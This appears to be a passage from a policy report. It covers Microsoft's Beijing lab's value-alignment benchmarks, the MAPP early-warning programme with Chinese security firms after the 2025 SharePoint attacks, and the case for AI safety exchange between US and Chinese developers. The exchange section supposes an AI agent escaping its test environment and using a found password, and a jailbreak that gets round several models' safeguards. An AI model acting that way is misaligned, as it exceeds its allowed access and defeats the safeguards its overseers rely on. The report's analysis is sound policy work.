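The lab's other main line of safety work grew out of an October 2022 workshop with experts in computer science, psychology, sociology and law, according to Microsoft Research's *Societal AI*. The lab calls this field "Societal AI" and has published a white paper with ten research questions about it. The best-known project is Value Compass, which tries to measure which values AI models prioritize, such as freedom, tradition or the welfare of others.

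*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that ranks 33 models on 27 dimensions. The dimensions come from two social science theories of human values, a list of values that researchers drew up specifically for language models, and a catalogue of safety risks.

Many earlier tests asked models to pick the right answer to a moral question, which mostly measured whether a model knew what people wanted to hear. Yao and colleagues instead had models respond freely to a situation. The method works in three steps:

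1. A program writes new questions, favouring those on which models differ and those that bring out values at all. A question about chemistry would fail the second condition.
2. Each model answers in its own words.
3. A large and a small language model together judge which values the answers express.

A model's score for a value is the judges' average rating of how far its answers to many questions reflect that value. The program writes new questions when developers release new models, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

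DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini scored similarly on a fixed set of questions but differently on the new ones. One example question compared learning by experiment with traditional structured teaching. The answer from OpenAI's o3-mini favoured experiment and creativity, while DeepSeek-R1's favoured standardised instruction. The example illustrates the method well but is poor evidence about the two models in general, because the researchers chose it. The scores also depend on the judges, and a model trained mainly on one culture's writing may misinterpret another's.

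*AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with a system that looks for controversial topics on which models from different cultures and periods disagree. Duan, from Fudan University in Shanghai, did the work as an intern at the lab, and one co-author was at North Carolina State University. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026, and the team released the code and questions. In April 2026 Microsoft listed *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (2026), so the research was continuing.

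A Microsoft method for predicting where a model will fail appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft Research's *ADeLe* says the company's researchers developed it with Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* adds Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and others. Both refer to Microsoft's researchers only in general terms, so they don't establish that the method came from the Beijing lab.

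### Who took part, and with what access

None of these projects is known to have used non-public access to an American model. Value Compass covered o3-mini, which OpenAI sold commercially, and DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone could download. The lab could therefore compare American and Chinese models without asking either developer for help.

The self-reminder, Value Compass and AdAEM papers list no authors from Chinese AI developers. Yao's co-authors outside Microsoft came from Fudan, Tsinghua, Renmin University, the University of Chicago and William & Mary. In *My Research Reflections 2025* (2025), a researcher on the project credits "colleagues, professors, interns, and students" with its progress since mid-2023. Microsoft could still have had private exchanges with a rival that didn't lead to a paper.

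The researchers do talk to safety specialists elsewhere. Yi presented *Value Compass Leaderboard* at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. Such meetings help researchers get to know each other, but the website Yi presented was already public.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China had been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. Its main example of industry cooperation in AI software was MSRA. Because MSRA belongs to an American company, that choice suggests there is little direct cooperation between American and Chinese companies.

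### Early warnings to Chinese security firms

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) is a better test of whether a company can share dangerous information with Chinese firms it doesn't own. Microsoft started it in 2008, according to TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches*. Microsoft releases fixes for flaws in its software once a month, on Patch Tuesday. Attackers study each fix to work out what it repairs, then attack customers who haven't installed it. MAPP gives security firms information about the flaws early so that their products can block those attacks from the first day.

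Members usually get the details about two weeks before Patch Tuesday and must sign a non-disclosure agreement, as Briefly's *Microsoft cuts off China's early access to bug disclosures* explains. Microsoft also gave some members proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the flaw. A security firm can use the code to check that its product detects an attack, but a hacker could use it to develop an attack.

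In 2012 Microsoft removed a Chinese firm from MAPP for leaking details of a flaw, but it kept other Chinese firms in the program for another 13 years. TecnetOne's *Microsoft Tightens Security After SharePoint Attacks Linked to China* says the flaw was in Windows, while TMCnet says it was in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. TMCnet may have confused the case with the Exchange attacks of 2021, when people also suspected a leak from MAPP.

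A Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021 made the arrangement riskier. It requires companies that make software or network equipment to report flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within two days of learning of them. This duty applies to the product's maker, so a security firm that hears about a flaw in Windows may not have to report it under that provision. But Microsoft could not easily check what its Chinese partners told the government, and a non-disclosure agreement offers little protection against an official demand.

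### The SharePoint attacks

SharePoint is Microsoft software that organisations use to store and share documents. In May 2025 a security researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, demonstrated a serious flaw in it at a hacking contest in Berlin and won $100,000. Microsoft's first fixes, released on 8 July, were incomplete, and it did not release complete ones until 21 July. By then hackers were breaking into SharePoint servers on a large scale. Security Affairs' *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* puts the total at more than 400 servers. The victims included the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

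Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and said two of them worked for the state. Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* reports that Beijing denied involvement.

The main evidence for a leak from MAPP is the timing. The attacks began on 7 July, a day before the first fixes, so the hackers could not have found the flaw by studying the fixes. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* notes that some MAPP members had received the details only hours earlier. Breached.company's *The SharePoint Hack That Changed Global Cybersecurity* says Microsoft told the first members on 24 June, which, if correct, would have given a leaker almost two weeks before the attacks.

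The attacks have other possible explanations. After the contest, hackers knew that SharePoint had a serious flaw and could have searched for it themselves. Someone could also have stolen the details from Microsoft. A leak from MAPP would explain only how the attacks started, because after 8 July anyone could study the incomplete fixes and look for a way round them. Microsoft investigated but does not appear to have publicly identified a leaker. A leak is plausible, particularly given what happened in 2012, but it remains a suspicion.

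Microsoft reduced Chinese firms' access in July and confirmed the change on 20 August. Its spokesman David Cuddy said the limits applied to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws (2)* (2025). The affected firms no longer receive proof-of-concept code. The change is narrower than some headlines suggested. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a policy brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes Microsoft as "cutting off" Chinese access, but Bloomberg and Windows Central describe a reduction.

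In Cuddy's explanation, the problem was what the law might require a Chinese company to do. Microsoft could therefore apply that explanation to an entirely honest company, without proving a leak or accusing any particular partner.

Critics mostly thought Microsoft should have acted sooner. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest where Khoa showed the flaw, called the change positive "if a bit late", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025). He said earlier leaks had involved Chinese companies and that giving them less information should help. He also defended the scheme as valuable to people who protect networks.

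The reporting rule was almost four years old when Microsoft changed the scheme in July 2025, so the rule alone can't explain the timing. The attacks probably persuaded Microsoft that a risk it had been accepting was too high. The change also had a downside, because security firms in China protect Microsoft's customers too, and they now have less information to do it with.

### Why a rival is different from the lab

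MAPP's members were not Microsoft's main competitors. They sold protection to people who used its software, so Microsoft benefited when they did their jobs well. An American AI developer that warned DeepSeek would be helping a company that wants its customers. Moving from the Beijing lab to a Chinese developer changes four things:

- **Ownership.** Microsoft owns the lab, so it gains when the lab improves. It would share in none of a rival's gains.
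- **Employment contracts.** Microsoft can dismiss a member of its own staff for a leak. Against a rival it would have only a contract between companies, which it might have to enforce in a Chinese court.
- **Control of access.** A rival would normally get a copy of a file and keep it, while Microsoft can withdraw a Beijing researcher's access.
- **Competition.** A rival could use a safety finding to improve its product, or to tell customers that the sender's model is unsafe. Lawyers would also want to check that the exchange did not break competition law.

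Microsoft's ownership of the Beijing lab does not remove the risk that the Chinese state will obtain the information. Once researchers there and at DeepSeek have read the same document, the security services can pressure either group to disclose it.

A rival can also fix flaws in its own model, which the Beijing lab can't do. If the flaw is in DeepSeek's model, sending the warning only to the lab would be legally simpler but wouldn't help in practice.

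### Three things a company might send

Suppose that at the end of 2026 Microsoft has three items it could send from Redmond. The first is a published test of whether a model will help someone make a weapon. The second is an unpublished red-team finding (a flaw found by deliberately attacking a model) that can be used to get round the safeguards on several companies' models. The third is a report on an AI agent that left its test environment and used a password it had found. None includes personal data, controlled chip technology or details of how to make a weapon.

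| Item and recipient | US legal position | Risk of misuse | Likely reaction in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test, to the Beijing lab | Outside the EAR | Very low | Little |
| Published test, to a Chinese developer | Outside the EAR | Very low | Some, if Microsoft helps the developer use it |
| Red-team finding, to the Beijing lab | An export, but probably no licence needed | Moderate, because Microsoft can limit who sees it | Hostile questions if it leaks |
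| Red-team finding, to a Chinese developer | Probably no licence needed, unless the developer or its intended use requires one | High until other companies have fixed the flaw | Strong criticism |
| Incident report, to the Beijing lab | An export, but probably no licence needed | Low if edited | Little |
| Incident report, to a Chinese developer | Probably no licence needed, with the same exceptions | Low if edited, higher if it describes Microsoft's defences | Mixed |

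The assessments of misuse and political reaction are judgements that could change with the finding or with the politics in Congress at the time. They do show that the legal position varies less than the risk of misuse or the political reaction. The main legal questions are the same for an unpublished finding and an unpublished report.

#### The published test

A Chinese developer can download a published test without contacting Microsoft. The risk comes from anything Microsoft adds, such as its engineers' advice on how to get the highest possible score out of a model. That advice might not be public, and it could help the developer build a more capable system.

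Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Evaluators use such techniques to find out what a model can do at its best, but developers have also built this one into their products. A test for dangerous skills carries another risk, because someone who wanted a model with those skills could use the scores to measure progress.

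#### The red-team finding

The finding is the most useful of the three, but also the hardest to share. A Chinese developer could use it to protect its own users, but could also use the method to attack an American model that still had the flaw. Microsoft could reduce this risk by warning American developers first and waiting until they had fixed their models. This works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because developers often can't remove a jailbreak completely.

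Chinese law could cause the same problem as in MAPP. The 2021 reporting rule most clearly covers a product's maker, which DeepSeek would be if the flaw affected its own model. It isn't clear that a jailbreak counts as a security flaw under that rule, but if it does, a warning from Microsoft could reach a Chinese ministry within two days.

Publishing the finding would carry the least legal risk under US export rules (the EAR), but it would be the most dangerous option in practice because attackers would learn about the flaw at the same time as the developers. A private warning would be safer for the public, but the sender may have to explain it to a congressional committee. If the finding included working code for breaking into computers, Microsoft would also have to check the control list's entries on hacking tools.

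Whether Microsoft needs a licence also depends on the recipient. It would need one to send the finding to Megvii, which is on the Entity List, even if it could freely send it to most other Chinese companies.

#### The incident report

An incident report can be useful without revealing how to repeat the incident. Microsoft could describe what the agent did, how long it took someone to notice and what stopped it, and leave out the layout of its computer systems. Another developer could then look for the same behaviour in its own tests.

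Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an "AI incident" and what a report should contain. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep to themselves. A common form would make it easier to decide in advance which details to leave out, and would make a company's decision to report look less like a favour to a particular rival.

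Part of the political risk of a report comes from within the United States. If Microsoft reported its own failure to a Chinese company, members of Congress would want to know whether Microsoft had told them first.

### Which subjects rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of safety work against four risks of cooperation. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. They judged verification methods and common protocols to be easier subjects for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

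Verification means checking a claim, such as one about how much computing power went into training a model. Ideally, the checker learns only whether the claim is true. But inspectors in a data centre might see its security arrangements, and a partner could build a hidden weakness into a verification tool it helped design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

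Protocols are written procedures that mostly record what both sides already know. American developers have published safety frameworks, and Chinese developers have signed safety commitments organised by a research institute under China's industry ministry, so there is already a basis for shared protocols. Companies could still distort a shared standard to serve their own interests.

The subjects that are easier to discuss are also less urgent. Companies can safely discuss a shared definition of an incident because it reveals nothing about any particular system, but for the same reason it won't stop an attack already under way. The red-team finding is close to the evaluations that Bucknall and colleagues thought harder to share. They argue that rivals could still work together on evaluations of less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers.

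Their paper is a reasoned assessment by specialists, not a test of what happened when rivals cooperated. It also deals mainly with countries. A government can decide that the public benefit justifies helping a rival, but a company has to justify that decision to its shareholders.

### The case for the lab as a precedent

A company that can keep a research lab running in Beijing, under export controls and political pressure, should also be able to send a two-page incident report. This is the best argument that the lab shows exchange is feasible.

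The lab's safety papers strengthen the argument by showing that researchers in China and the United States can agree on what to measure and how. Value Compass tested OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models with the same questions, so the two companies could compare results on a subject such as biased answers without first inventing a test.

For at least 13 years, Microsoft used MAPP to give confidential and dangerous information to Chinese companies it did not own, so the objection that it owns the lab does not apply here. It kept the program going after removing one member for a leak, and in 2025 it reduced what Chinese firms received without expelling them all. This suggests that a company can share some information and withhold the rest.

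The United States also helped a rival with safety in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this worked because both sides benefited and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Some AI safety knowledge may meet both conditions. Microsoft doesn't need to trust or control the company that receives a report if it would not mind the Chinese government reading that report.

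### The case against it

The opposing argument is that Microsoft is unlikely to tell a Chinese competitor how to break an unreleased model. It reportedly denied even its own Beijing researchers, whom it had more reason to trust, access to GPT-4 before the model's release.

On this view, MAPP is a warning about safety exchange between AI developers. Microsoft had vetted members, non-disclosure agreements and a strong commercial reason to make the scheme work, since it had customers to protect. It still had one leak that it blamed on a Chinese firm and two more that people suspected. The explanation it gave in 2025 would apply to any Chinese AI developer subject to the reporting rule, however careful its engineers were. A safety exchange between AI developers would also depend mostly on goodwill, without the same commercial reason to keep it going.

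The lab's known safety work consists of papers and public tests, so it doesn't set a precedent for private exchange with Chinese developers either. If such exchange were easy, the lab would have been an obvious place for it to start.

This case is stronger against sharing attack methods than against sharing everything. Microsoft stopped giving Chinese firms code that they could turn into an attack, and most incident reports would contain no such code. The GPT-4 episode is also ambiguous, because OpenAI may have insisted on the restriction. Private exchange may be lacking only because nobody at Microsoft had a reason to try it. Before 2025, few Chinese models worried American safety researchers, so American companies had much less need to warn Chinese developers.
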